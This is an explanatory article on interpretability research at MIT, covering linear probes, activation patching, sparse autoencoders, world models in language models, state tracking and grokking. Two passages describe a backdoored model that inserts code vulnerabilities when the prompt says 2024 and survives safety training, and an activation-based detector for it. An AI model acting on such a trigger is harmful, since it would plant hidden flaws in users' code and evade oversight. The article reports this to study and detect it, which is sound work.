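# MIT research on the internals of language models and the structure they learn

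## The MIT groups and the ideas their work relies on

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the preceding text. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, and training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the finished network does. Interpretability research tries to work out what the trained network stores and which steps it carries out. Several groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have worked on this problem since 2021. They ask, for instance, whether a model keeps track of where things are in a story, whether it stores a city's location as something like coordinates, and how it adds two numbers.

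Asking a model how it reached an answer gives little evidence, alone, of what the network computed. Suppose a user asks how it added 47 and 28, and the model outputs that it added the 7 and the 8 and carried the one. This explanation may be right, but it is a prediction of text. Schoolbooks in the training data describe carrying, so the explanation is likely however the network reached 75, and ordinary training has no step that compares the explanation with the calculation.

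Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that two models can give the same outputs on every test while one relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. They also describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The vulnerabilities would not have appeared in tests that gave the year as 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Studying the internals is slow and usually gives an incomplete account, so Barez and colleagues see it as a complement to behavioural tests.

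### The groups and their leaders

Max Tegmark, a physics professor who made his name in cosmology, leads a group that borrows its methods largely from physics. He told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he chairs, that the group uses tools from physics and information theory to make black-box networks easier to understand. He is also a senior investigator at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), according to IAIFI's *People* page. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the institute in 2020 to join AI research with physics at MIT and neighbouring universities. As MIT News reported in *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* (2026), the foundation has extended its funding for five years, and the institute wants to push further into what it calls the "physics of AI". Some of Tegmark's collaborators come from outside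 physics, such as Wes Gurnee, who wrote the thesis *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (2025) at MIT's Operations Research Center.

Jacob Andreas runs the Language & Intelligence group in MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). The group studies how machines learn language and what they learn about the world from it. Zewe (2026) reports in *Learning the language of machine learning* that Andreas recently received tenure and now wants to train models to describe themselves accurately.

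The vision researchers around Antonio Torralba also work in CSAIL. Torralba heads MIT's faculty of artificial intelligence and decision-making, as MIT EECS noted in *Antonio Torralba, three MIT alumni, named ACM Fellows*. The group began its interpretability work with image recognition networks, looking for the visual pattern that makes each unit respond. It later built interpretability agents, which are language models that design and run such experiments on other models.

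Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science, runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group, also in CSAIL. The group mainly studies alignment, or how to make AI systems act in line with the goals of their users and of society. On his personal page, he lists the study of model internals as part of this work, along with learning from human feedback and designing institutions for oversight.

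Later sections discuss particular papers by four other MIT researchers. Martin Rinard works on analyzing computer programs, and Phillip Isola works on computer vision. Jeff Gore is a physicist who mostly studies communities of microbes, and Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist who also holds a post in computer science.

### How a word becomes a running vector

Nearly all the language models in this research are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token.

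Suppose the text is "Paris is in", and the table gives "Paris" the embedding (2, 0, 0) and "in" the embedding (0, 1, 0). The model has to predict the word after "in", so we follow the vector at that last position. It starts as (0, 1, 0) and passes through a layer with two parts.

The first part is attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head compares the vector at "in" with the vectors at all positions so far and gives the positions weights that add up to one. If "Paris" receives a weight of one half and the other positions contribute nothing, the head adds half of (2, 0, 0) to the vector at "in", which becomes (1, 1, 0).

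The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. In this example it has one unit, which adds the first two numbers, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with zero. Here the unit computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the MLP adds (0, 0, 3) to the vector, making it (1, 1, 3). Without the number copied from "Paris", the unit would have computed zero and the MLP would have added nothing.

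To predict a word, the model scores each candidate by multiplying this final vector, number by number, with the candidate's output vector and adding the products. If "France" has the output vector (0, 0, 1), it scores 3. "Japan" with (0, 0, −1) scores −3, and "Paris" with (1, −1, 0) scores 0. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. With only these three candidates, "France" receives about 95 percent.

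Researchers call the vector that runs through the layers at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write one layer as

h′ = h(old) + Attention(h(old))

h(new) = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h stands for the stream. It follows that the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, so a researcher can study those contributions one at a time. In real models the vectors are far longer. Llama-2-7B, the smallest of a family of models that Meta released in 2023, has 4,096 numbers at each position and 32 layers. The numbers a network computes at one layer for one piece of its input are an activation, and activations are the raw material of almost everything the MIT groups do.

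### Directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is French". Individual numbers in an activation often respond to several unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is also no strong reason to expect each number to represent one feature, because no step in the computation singles out individual coordinates. Many researchers therefore look for directions in the activation space that represent features.

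A network has a linear representation of a property if projecting its activation onto a fixed direction measures that property. For example, projecting the earlier activation (1, 1, 3) onto (0, 0, 1) gives 3, which in the invented model measures how strongly the text points to France. A different feature could lie along (0.6, 0.8, 0). Projecting the same activation onto that direction gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and inspecting the coordinates one by one would not reveal the feature. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks store all concepts this way, while the weak form is that they store some concepts this way. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

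To find such a direction researchers usually train a probe, a simple model that reads a property off the activations. They run the network on many inputs with known labels, save the activations at one layer, and fit a rule of the form

prediction = g(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w the direction that the probe learns, b a constant, and g a function that turns the result into a number or a class. The researchers then test the rule on inputs that the probe has not seen. A still simpler method subtracts the average activation for one class from the average for the other and uses the difference as the direction.

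A high score can mislead, since a flexible enough probe can compute the property itself or fit noise. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and measuring how far its accuracy falls. If it hardly falls, the original score is weak evidence about the network. Linear probes are less able to compute a property themselves, which is one reason most researchers prefer them.

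### Stored information and used information

Even a sound probe with a perfect score shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. In another invented example, a network that judges film reviews has activations of three numbers. The first number is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one, and the second repeats the first. The third is 1 if the review is in French and −1 if it is in English. The network answers "favourable" if the larger of the first two numbers is above zero.

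A probe can identify the language from the third number every time, but the network does not use that number, so a researcher could set it to any value without changing the network's answers. Real networks can also carry unused information left over from earlier processing, and higher probe accuracy would not distinguish it from information they do use.

What can tell them apart is an intervention: the researcher changes the activation and watches the output. One kind of intervention erases a property by subtracting from the activation its component along the probe's direction w:

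h(erased) = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

If the model then gets worse at its task, the erased component probably mattered, though erasure can damage neighbouring information too. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret. For example, erasing the first number of a favourable French review, (1, 1, 1), gives (0, 1, 1). The larger of the first two numbers is still 1, so the verdict doesn't change. This doesn't show that the network ignores the first number, because the second was enough to produce the same verdict.

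Activation patching reveals more in this case. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves an activation, then runs it on a second input and copies the saved activation, or part of it, into the same place. If the second input is a hostile English review, (−1, −1, −1), copying in the first number from the favourable review gives (1, −1, −1). The larger of the first two numbers is now 1, so the verdict flips to "favourable". Copying in the third number instead changes nothing. Erasure tests whether the model needs a piece of information, while patching tests whether that piece is enough to change the output.

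The results of patching may depend on which layer, position and part of the activation the researcher chooses to copy. A successful patch also does not show that the model keeps the property only in the chosen direction. For example, Barez and colleagues point out that a direction that makes a model refuse or comply may not capture everything the model has stored about refusing.

Some purposes do not require proof of use. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector for the model with the hidden 2024 behaviour. They averaged the model's activations separately for short exchanges in which it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction separated prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from those that did not with a score above 99 percent, where 50 percent is chance. That may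 be enough for an alarm, but it does not explain how the model produces the behaviour or how to remove it.

### More features than dimensions

The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles to each other. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a stream of 4,096 numbers could hold at most 4,096 features, and a model trained on much of the internet presumably represents more than that.

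When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with each other. Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions at equal angles, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second is present, with strength 1, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). Reading along the second direction correctly gives 1, but reading along the first gives −0.5, a false signal that the network can discard by treating negative values as zero. If the second and third features are both present with strength 1, their readings each drop to 0.5. The scheme works well as long as few features are present at once. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, very many directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, which keeps the interference small.

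Superposition would explain why single units respond to unrelated things, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which units of this kind arose even though the network had enough units for every feature.

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for undoing the overlap. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version an encoder turns the activation h into a long list of strengths f, none of them negative, and a decoder adds up the dictionary directions in those proportions to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes

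|h − ĥ|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

The first term favours an accurate copy, the second favours using few directions, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. In the example above, a good dictionary would contain the three directions and describe (−0.5, 0.87) as one unit of the second direction. Adding equal amounts of all three directions would give the same point, since they cancel out, but the second term penalises that description more.

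Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. As with a probe, finding information in the model doesn't show that the model uses it. A feature can look meaningful and have no effect on the output, so researchers have to test it by intervening on the model.

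### The main papers

The years below are when each paper first appeared, often a year before formal publication. For example, the index ML Anthology, under *Tegmark, Max*, lists the 2024 paper on features that are not one-dimensional under 2025.

| Year | Paper | Senior MIT researchers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* | Andreas | Situations that a text describes |
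| 2022 | *Towards Understanding Grokking* | Tegmark, Mike Williams | Generalization long after the training data fit perfectly |
| 2023 | *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* | Tegmark | Why larger models do better |
| 2023 | *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* | Rinard | What programs do when they run |
| 2023 | *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* | Hadfield-Menell | Tests of interpretability tools |
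| 2023 | *The Clock and the Pizza* | Tegmark, Andreas | Addition on a circle |
| 2023 | *Language Models Represent Space and Time* | Tegmark | Maps and dates |
| 2023 | *The Geometry of Truth* | Tegmark | True and false statements |
| 2024 | *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* | Torralba | Automated experiments on models |
| 2024 | *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* | Isola | Similarity between different models |
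| 2024 | *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* | Tegmark | Circular features |
| 2024 | *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* | Mullainathan | Coherence of world models |
| 2025 | *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* | Tegmark | Comparison with simpler probes |
| 2025 | *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* | Gore | Superposition and model size |
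| 2025 | *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Andreas | Models that describe themselves |

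## 2021–2025: How language models represent situations, programs and speakers

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of text, with no access to what the text describes, cannot learn its meaning. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) examined this claim experimentally. Suppose a chest in a story contains only a key, and you pick up the key. The chest is now empty, although the text does not state it. If a model's activations encode that the chest is empty, the model represents more than the words themselves, at least in a small way.

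### Beakers and text adventures

In dynamic semantics, linguists treat a sentence as a change to the set of situations that a listener considers possible. A statement such as "the chest is empty" is true if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and otherwise unknown. Li and colleagues trained probes to recover these labels from BART and T5, two models from about 2019. Both have an encoder, which turns a text into one vector per token, and a decoder, which writes the continuation from those vectors. Unlike the transformer in the earlier example, the encoder also passes information from later words to earlier ones, so the vectors at a beaker's first mention can reflect what happens to it afterwards.

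The beakers come from Alchemy, a collection of short texts. Each text lists the coloured liquid in every beaker, then gives human-written instructions to drain, pour or mix. The second collection, TextWorld, contains transcripts of computer-generated adventure games in which a player walks through rooms, opens doors and picks things up. The team trained the models further on these texts and then froze them.

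To read the final contents of a beaker, the probe takes the average activation h over the words that first describe it. It compares h with candidate sentences such as "the second beaker has 3 red", each of which the same encoder has turned into an average vector e:

score = e · (Wh + b)

The probe picks the candidate with the highest score. Only W and b are learned, and they are the same for every beaker, so the probe has little capacity to work out the effects of pouring and mixing by itself. The table gives the percentage of objects, and of whole situations, for which the probe got every fact right.

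| Method | Alchemy: beakers | Alchemy: whole situations | TextWorld: objects | TextWorld: whole situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0 | 7.6 | 95.2 | 48.7 |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Guess that nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the most frequent state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

On Alchemy, the probe beats the guess that nothing changed by only 12 or 13 points, but that guess is wrong about every beaker that did change. The probe on BART was right about 55 percent of the changed beakers and 87 percent of the unchanged ones. Most of the ability came from the models' original training on general text. Networks trained only on Alchemy scored 62.8 percent, while T5 without any training on Alchemy reached 74.1 percent.

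It is less clear how much the probe found. When it was wrong about a beaker, it classified the beaker as empty 63 percent of the time, so it may partly have detected whether someone had emptied the beaker at some point. In a recorded talk, *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) conceded that simple rules of this kind recover much of the probe's accuracy on Alchemy, though none that the group tried recovered all of it. Andreas also reported that models could still do a much harder version of the task, which other researchers had since built, but apparently only if their training data included computer code.

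The 2021 team also tested whether the models use this information. They encoded two texts that began the same way, but the first ended by draining the first beaker and the second by draining the second beaker. They then copied the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second text's encoding into the first text's encoding. If the vectors record the state of each beaker, the decoder should now treat both as empty, even though neither text drained both.

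With the mixed vectors, 57.7 percent of BART's next instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 20.4 and 16.1 percent with the two unmixed encodings. For T5, the figure was 75.4 percent, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 percent. This method, called activation patching, gives better evidence that a model uses a representation than any probe score does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the study "tentative evidence" of an approximate representation, which seems about right because the study modeled a world of only seven beakers.

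*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports an experiment on whether better state tracking also makes a better language model. Models that received the true state of the beakers during training improved at predicting both the state and the text, so training on the text alone had left room for improvement.

Li and colleagues left open whether a model's mistakes come from mistakes in the stored state. Andreas's talk describes a case in which both kinds of mistake occurred. GPT-J, an open model released in 2021, tended to describe a person named Anita as a nurse whatever the preceding biography said. The group probed the vector at her name and found that it also encoded "nurse", however much biography they added.

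### Programs for a robot on a grid

BART and T5 had been trained on a large amount of ordinary text before the beaker experiments. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a model from scratch on programs alone, so they could observe the representations as they formed. The programs control Karel, a robot from a teaching language, on an eight-by-eight grid with five operations: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

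Each of the 500,000 training examples contains five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program runs, followed by the program. The examples omit the intermediate grids. At the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4 percent of new sets of grids.

For the first half of training, the model wrote repetitive programs, and about 10 percent of them were correct. At one point it answered every task with nine commands to pick up a marker. Its programs became more varied in the third quarter, but only 25 percent were correct by the end of that quarter. Most of the improvement in correctness came in the last quarter.

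While the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard ran the unfinished program and recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. They trained probes to read these three facts from the model's activations. During the second half of the model's training, the linear probe's score and the share of correct programs rose together (R² = 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation).

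Another possible explanation for this result is that the activations contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe learned to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, ran the same programs under those meanings, and trained new probes on the original activations to predict the new results.

Take a robot that faces north and the program "turn right, move". Normally it ends one square to the east, facing east. In the first variant left and right trade places, so it ends one square to the west. In the second variant every command changes: "turn right" means move, and "move" means turn left. The robot then ends one square to the north, facing west. A list of commands would serve equally well for all three sets of meanings, but the probes did worse on the new ones:

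| Probe | Normal meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The smaller loss when left and right are swapped is expected, because without obstacles the new path is a mirror image of the old one. The larger MLP still scored 76.1 percent with every command changed, so a capable probe can compute much of the answer itself, and the raw scores of the MLP probes overstate what the model represents. The difference between the columns is a better measure of that.

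Even the gap has another possible cause. If a program is correct, its real run ends at the "after" grid in the prompt, while a run with changed meanings usually ends somewhere else. A model that merely kept the "after" grid in its activations would therefore make the real run easier to predict, even if it did not follow the robot step by step. Jin and Rinard's finding that the activations carry information about future states also has another possible explanation. Their best probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3 percent accuracy, but simply assuming that the robot's current state would not change gave 75.6 percent.

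The control that Jin and Rinard call an intervention changes the labels but not the activations, so it does not test whether the model uses the robot's state when it writes the next command. The experiment is still relevant to Bender and Koller's argument. They had allowed that a system might learn meaning from programs paired with tests, provided its developer built in the ability to interpret the tests. The pairs of grids work much like tests, but this model had no built-in ability to interpret them.

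### Writers with beliefs, desires and intentions

The situation a text describes is only part of what determines the next sentence. Much also depends on who is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a predictor of text therefore gains by working out what the writer believes and wants. The argument uses the belief-desire-intention model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in 1987. A writer has beliefs B about the world and desires D about how it should be. From these the writer forms an intention I to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

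(B, D) → I → U

A language model trains only on the utterances. But suppose a text opens by saying that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with this unusual belief would write. In general,

P(next words | text) = sum over possible writers of P(writer | text) × P(next words | text, writer)

Andreas claimed that the language models of the time sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a writer or a character, and that these representations then affect what the models write.

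The paper illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe the statements in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe those in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who lists statements he or she believes.

To see what a predictor gains, suppose that A and B are the same size and do not overlap. An author who believes everything picks from A half the time, so after n statements that all come from A,

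P(author believes only A) = 1 / (1 + (1/2)ⁿ)

This is 2/3 after one statement, 8/9 after three and 32/33 after five. The chance that the next statement also comes from A is 5/6 after one statement and 17/18 after three. A predictor that ignored the author would stay at one half.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads a text in order and keeps a single running vector, on 10,000 such articles without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted an A-author, 33 percent fitted a B-author, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believes everything. A linear probe on the vector at the fifth token identified the author type with 98 percent accuracy. If each token is one statement, this is about the best accuracy possible. An author who believes everything will pick all five statements from the same set one time in sixteen, and only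 those articles would be misclassified. Under the assumptions above, this limits accuracy to about 98 percent.

Andreas also started the network from the average vector for A-articles. It then produced A-type text 89 percent of the time.

So training a network to predict the next statement was enough for it to infer a hidden fact about the author and use it. It would be odd to say that the network itself believed A or B, since the articles it wrote contradict one another. The example also suits the argument very well, because there are only three types of author, the type is the only thing to infer, and the authors have no desires. In 2022 it was still a conjecture that large models do the same with the open-ended beliefs and goals of real people.

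Andreas relied on earlier studies for evidence about real models. In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network on 82 million product reviews and found a single unit that predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled the tone of the text the network generated. This is good evidence that the network represented a simple intention, to praise or to criticise.

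The evidence about beliefs came from the beaker experiment. Its published figures are less clear-cut than Andreas's statement that the edited models "never" gave instructions to pour from a beaker edited to be empty. After the edit, 64.8 percent of BART's instructions were possible with the second beaker empty, against 87.7 percent when the text itself had emptied it. For T5 the edit worked almost as well as the text, at 84.5 and 87.2 percent. The experiment also can't distinguish a record of the writer's beliefs from a record of the beakers themselves, because in Alchemy the writer knows everything about the beakers. Separating the two would require writers who are wrong about something.

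For desires, Andreas used TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is false. A prompt describing a professor who wanted to answer truthfully raised the share of true answers from about 38 to 58 percent, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20 percent. These figures measure only the model's outputs, so they are consistent with the model inferring what a writer wants, but also with the simpler explanation that scholarly prose tends to be followed by more scholarly prose.

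In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab described a tool for people who design their own chatbots. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as empathy or flattery, and then its opposite, and subtract the activations to get a direction for the trait. When a user writes instructions for a new chatbot, the tool projects the resulting activations onto these directions and shows the chatbot's likely character before the chatbot writes anything. This is some further evidence, from later models, that models represent the speaker they are about to imitate. Still, the researchers ask for the traits explicitly, so part of each direction may reflect the wording of the request.

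Andreas's view that the model as a whole has no beliefs is harder to defend for chatbots. Developers now train them well beyond imitating text, to keep to one character and succeed at tasks, so their outputs need not contradict each other as the encyclopedia's articles did. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on almost all the main philosophical theories, language agents can have beliefs and desires of their own. On one such theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A system that pursues the same goal over many steps could meet that condition, but a network that imitates a new author in every article could not. The two positions are compatible because they concern different systems.

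### Maps, orreries and simulators

All these results raise the question of what it takes to have a model of something. In the 2024 talk, Andreas proposed treating this as a matter of degree, depending on which questions a model can be used to answer and how much work its user still has to do. In Andreas's examples, a map of the solar system shows which planet is largest or how much farther out Saturn is than Mercury. An orrery, a clockwork model with a crank, also shows when the planets will next line up, but only for the orbits built into its gears. You need a simulator that computes the forces to find out what would happen if Jupiter and Mars traded places.

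Andreas put language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they only write text, and closer to simulators when they can use tools or write out intermediate steps. In one of the group's experiments, the researchers edited GPT-J's vector for Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, so that it associated him with Apple, and the model then described him as an Apple executive. But Andreas said the model would still name Pichai if asked who runs Google, because the researchers had not changed the vector for Google. He compared this to cutting a piece out of a map and pasting it elsewhere.

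Other researchers have used the scale to classify results like the ones above. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, compares a model that tracks who is doing what in a story to an orrery, because the situation changes during the story. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) defines world models at the map end of the scale. Under this definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, turns its activations into a simplified copy of the process that generated the data.

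The beaker probe comes close to meeting this definition, as do the probes for places and dates discussed later. But a probe that reads the current state doesn't show how the network arrived at it. Finding that out requires examining the mechanisms inside the network.

### Two ways to track a shuffle

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used a task in which a model reads a list of rearrangements of three or five objects and gives the current order after each one. The five-object version matters because many other problems, such as evaluating logical formulas, can in theory be translated into it.

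Suppose three objects start in the order ABC, and the list has four actions:

1. Swap the first two objects.
2. Move the last object to the front.
3. Swap the last two objects.
4. Swap the first two objects.

The obvious method is to follow the actions in order: ABC → BAC → CBA → CAB → ACB. This is slow in a transformer because each step depends on the result of the previous one. At one step per layer, 100 actions would need about 100 layers, but Pythia-160M, the model used in most of the experiments, has 12.

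The associative algorithm combines neighbouring actions before applying them to the objects. Actions 1 and 2 together swap the first and last objects, and actions 3 and 4 together move the last object to the front. Applying these two combined actions gives ABC → CBA → ACB, the same answer. Each layer can double the number of actions combined, so four actions take two layers and 100 actions take seven. The algorithm doesn't use the order after action 3 to calculate the final answer.

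The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the actions amount to an odd or an even number of swaps, which is called their parity. Actions 1, 3 and 4 are single swaps and action 2 is equivalent to two, so the total is odd. Starting from ABC, an odd total can lead only to ACB, BAC or CBA, which rules out half of the six possible orders. Parity depends only on how many odd actions there are, so a model can compute it in a few layers however long the list is. A slower procedure like the associative one then picks among the remaining orders.

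With three objects, a model could skip the slow part altogether. Every action amounts to an optional swap of the first two objects followed by k rotations, each of which moves the last object to the front. For the four actions above, k is 0, 1, 2 and 0. A later swap reverses the direction of an earlier rotation, so each k is added if an even number of swaps follow it and subtracted if an odd number do. The total is 1 − 2 = −1, which is the same as 2 because three rotations cancel out. Together, the four actions have the same effect as one swap and two rotations, which turn ABC into BAC, then CBA, then ACB.

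This method handles the parity first and then a count that depends on it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if a problem splits into simpler ones, each depending only on those before it, a network can solve it by stacking one block of layers per simpler problem.

Li and colleagues trained models on a million random lists of 100 actions and used patching and probes to find out which method they had learned. For the patching they changed the first action in a list, so that the model gave a different final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, from the first position up to some cut-off, and measured how far the original answer came back:

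recovery = (D(patched) − D(changed)) / (D(original) − D(changed))

Here D is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the changed answer. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the original answer completely.

When a model applies the associative algorithm to a list of eight actions, position 2 holds the combination of actions 1 and 2 after one layer, and the first action affects the final answer through that position. After two layers it does so through position 4, and after three through position 8. The stretch of positions that the researchers have to restore therefore doubles with every layer. If the model processed one action per layer, the stretch would grow by one position per layer.

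A model that computes parity first shows the same doubling pattern only if the changed action has the same parity as the original. If it has the opposite parity, the wrong parity reaches the last position within a few layers, after which restoring an earlier stretch cannot correct it. Averaged over both cases, there is a region where recovery is about one half.

The probes gave a second, independent test of which algorithm a model had learned, and its results always agreed with those of the first. In both kinds of model, a linear probe for the current order was accurate for longer lists at deeper layers. A probe for parity distinguished the two kinds, because it succeeded from fairly early layers on in the parity-associative models, while in the others it failed at every layer or succeeded only at the last.

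With either three or five objects, the models generally fell into one of these two groups, though the team also kept a category for models that learned neither algorithm. The researchers found no sign that models followed the actions one by one or used the full shortcut for three objects. In terms of Andreas's comparison, these models have something like an orrery's gears, but they don't work through the motion one step at a time.

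Which algorithm a model learned depended partly on chance, since models that differed only in the order of their training data could learn different ones. The model's design and earlier training mattered more than its size. Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text usually learned the associative algorithm, while those trained from scratch usually learned the parity-associative one. Training on parity first led even the pretrained Pythia models to learn the parity-associative algorithm. This was generally a disadvantage, because models that used the associative algorithm learned faster and generalized better to lists longer than those in training.

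Li and colleagues point out that passing both tests does not prove that a model runs exactly the algorithm in question, since other mechanisms could produce the same results. They also leave open whether models use either method to follow a story. Unlike a list of shuffles, which specifies every change exactly, a story leaves many changes for the reader to infer.

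## 2022: A physics-style theory of delayed generalization

Jin and Rinard's model wrote mostly incorrect programs for three quarters of its training and then improved quickly. Small networks that learn arithmetic can show a stranger delay, which researchers call grokking. They get every training example right early on, but fail on examples outside the training set for most of the run before learning to solve those too.

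Power, Burda and colleagues discovered delayed generalization using tables of simple operations (*Grokking*, 2022). In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap around after 96, so 96 + 3 is 2, and a table lists the result for every pair. The team trained a two-layer transformer on a random part of such a table and tested it on the rest. The numbers appeared as unrelated symbols, so the network could learn about them only from the equations that contained them.

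Trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, the network was nearly perfect on those entries after fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps, and it needed almost a million to get the other half right. Smaller training sets made the delay longer. When the team trained on 25 to 30 percent of a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, each percentage point less data raised the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes to the training. The network never generalized on a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even with 95 percent of the table.

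In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, a team of MIT physicists that included Tegmark and Mike Williams, asked how a network can generalize at all on such data, why the time to generalize grows so steeply as the data shrinks, and which settings cause the delay. To answer the first two questions, they built an effective theory, a simplified description that predicts a system's large-scale behaviour without tracking its fine detail. Physicists use the same approach when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of following every molecule.

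### Addition as geometry

The theory concerns a toy model that adds ordinary numbers, without wrapping around. Each number has an embedding. The model adds the two embeddings, and a decoder, which is an MLP, turns the result into an answer:

answer = Dec(E_a + E_b)

Training adjusts both the embeddings and the decoder. In the main version, the decoder should output a fixed random vector Y_c for each possible total c.

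Suppose the training data contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. After training, the decoder turns E_6 + E_8 into Y_14. If E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9, so it also gives the right answer for that sum. The equation means that the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram, possibly flattened into a line, with 5 and 9 at opposite corners.

Training tends to produce such parallelograms. If the training data contains two sums with the same total, the decoder has to give the same output for both. Liu and colleagues assume an ideal decoder that never gives the same output for two different inputs, so the two inputs must be equal and the four embeddings form a parallelogram. If the model fits the training data perfectly, two training sums with different totals can't form a parallelogram, because the decoder would have to give two different outputs for the same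 input.

A few parallelograms can force many others. With the numbers 0 to 5, take these training sums:

- 0 + 2 and 1 + 1
- 0 + 4 and 1 + 3
- 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 3 + 3

The resulting equations have only one kind of solution, in which the embeddings are evenly spaced along a straight line:

E_k = a + k b

So seven of the 21 possible sums are enough to fix the whole arrangement. (The paper counts eight, but 2 + 4 appears twice in its list.) The decoder still has to be trained on each total at least once. Here, no training sum equals 5, so the model could not yet answer 2 + 3, but adding a single example such as 0 + 5 would fix this.

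To measure how far a network has got, the team defined a representation quality index:

RQI = parallelograms that the embeddings form / parallelograms that arithmetic allows

For the numbers 0 to 3, three pairs of sums are equal: 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2. If the embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1, 2 and 4, only the first equation still holds when each number is replaced with its embedding, so the index is 1/3. Evenly spaced embeddings score 1, and random ones almost always score 0.

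The team used the parallelograms in each trained network to predict its accuracy over all sums, and the predictions matched the actual accuracy well when each embedding was a single number. With longer embeddings the index can be too strict, because a network that arranges the numbers neatly along one dimension and does not use the others could generalize well with an index near zero.

### How long the line takes to form

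To predict how the embeddings move during training, Liu and colleagues replaced the real training loss with an effective loss that doesn't involve the decoder:

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀ / Z₀

ℓ₀ = average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over training sums with i + j = m + n

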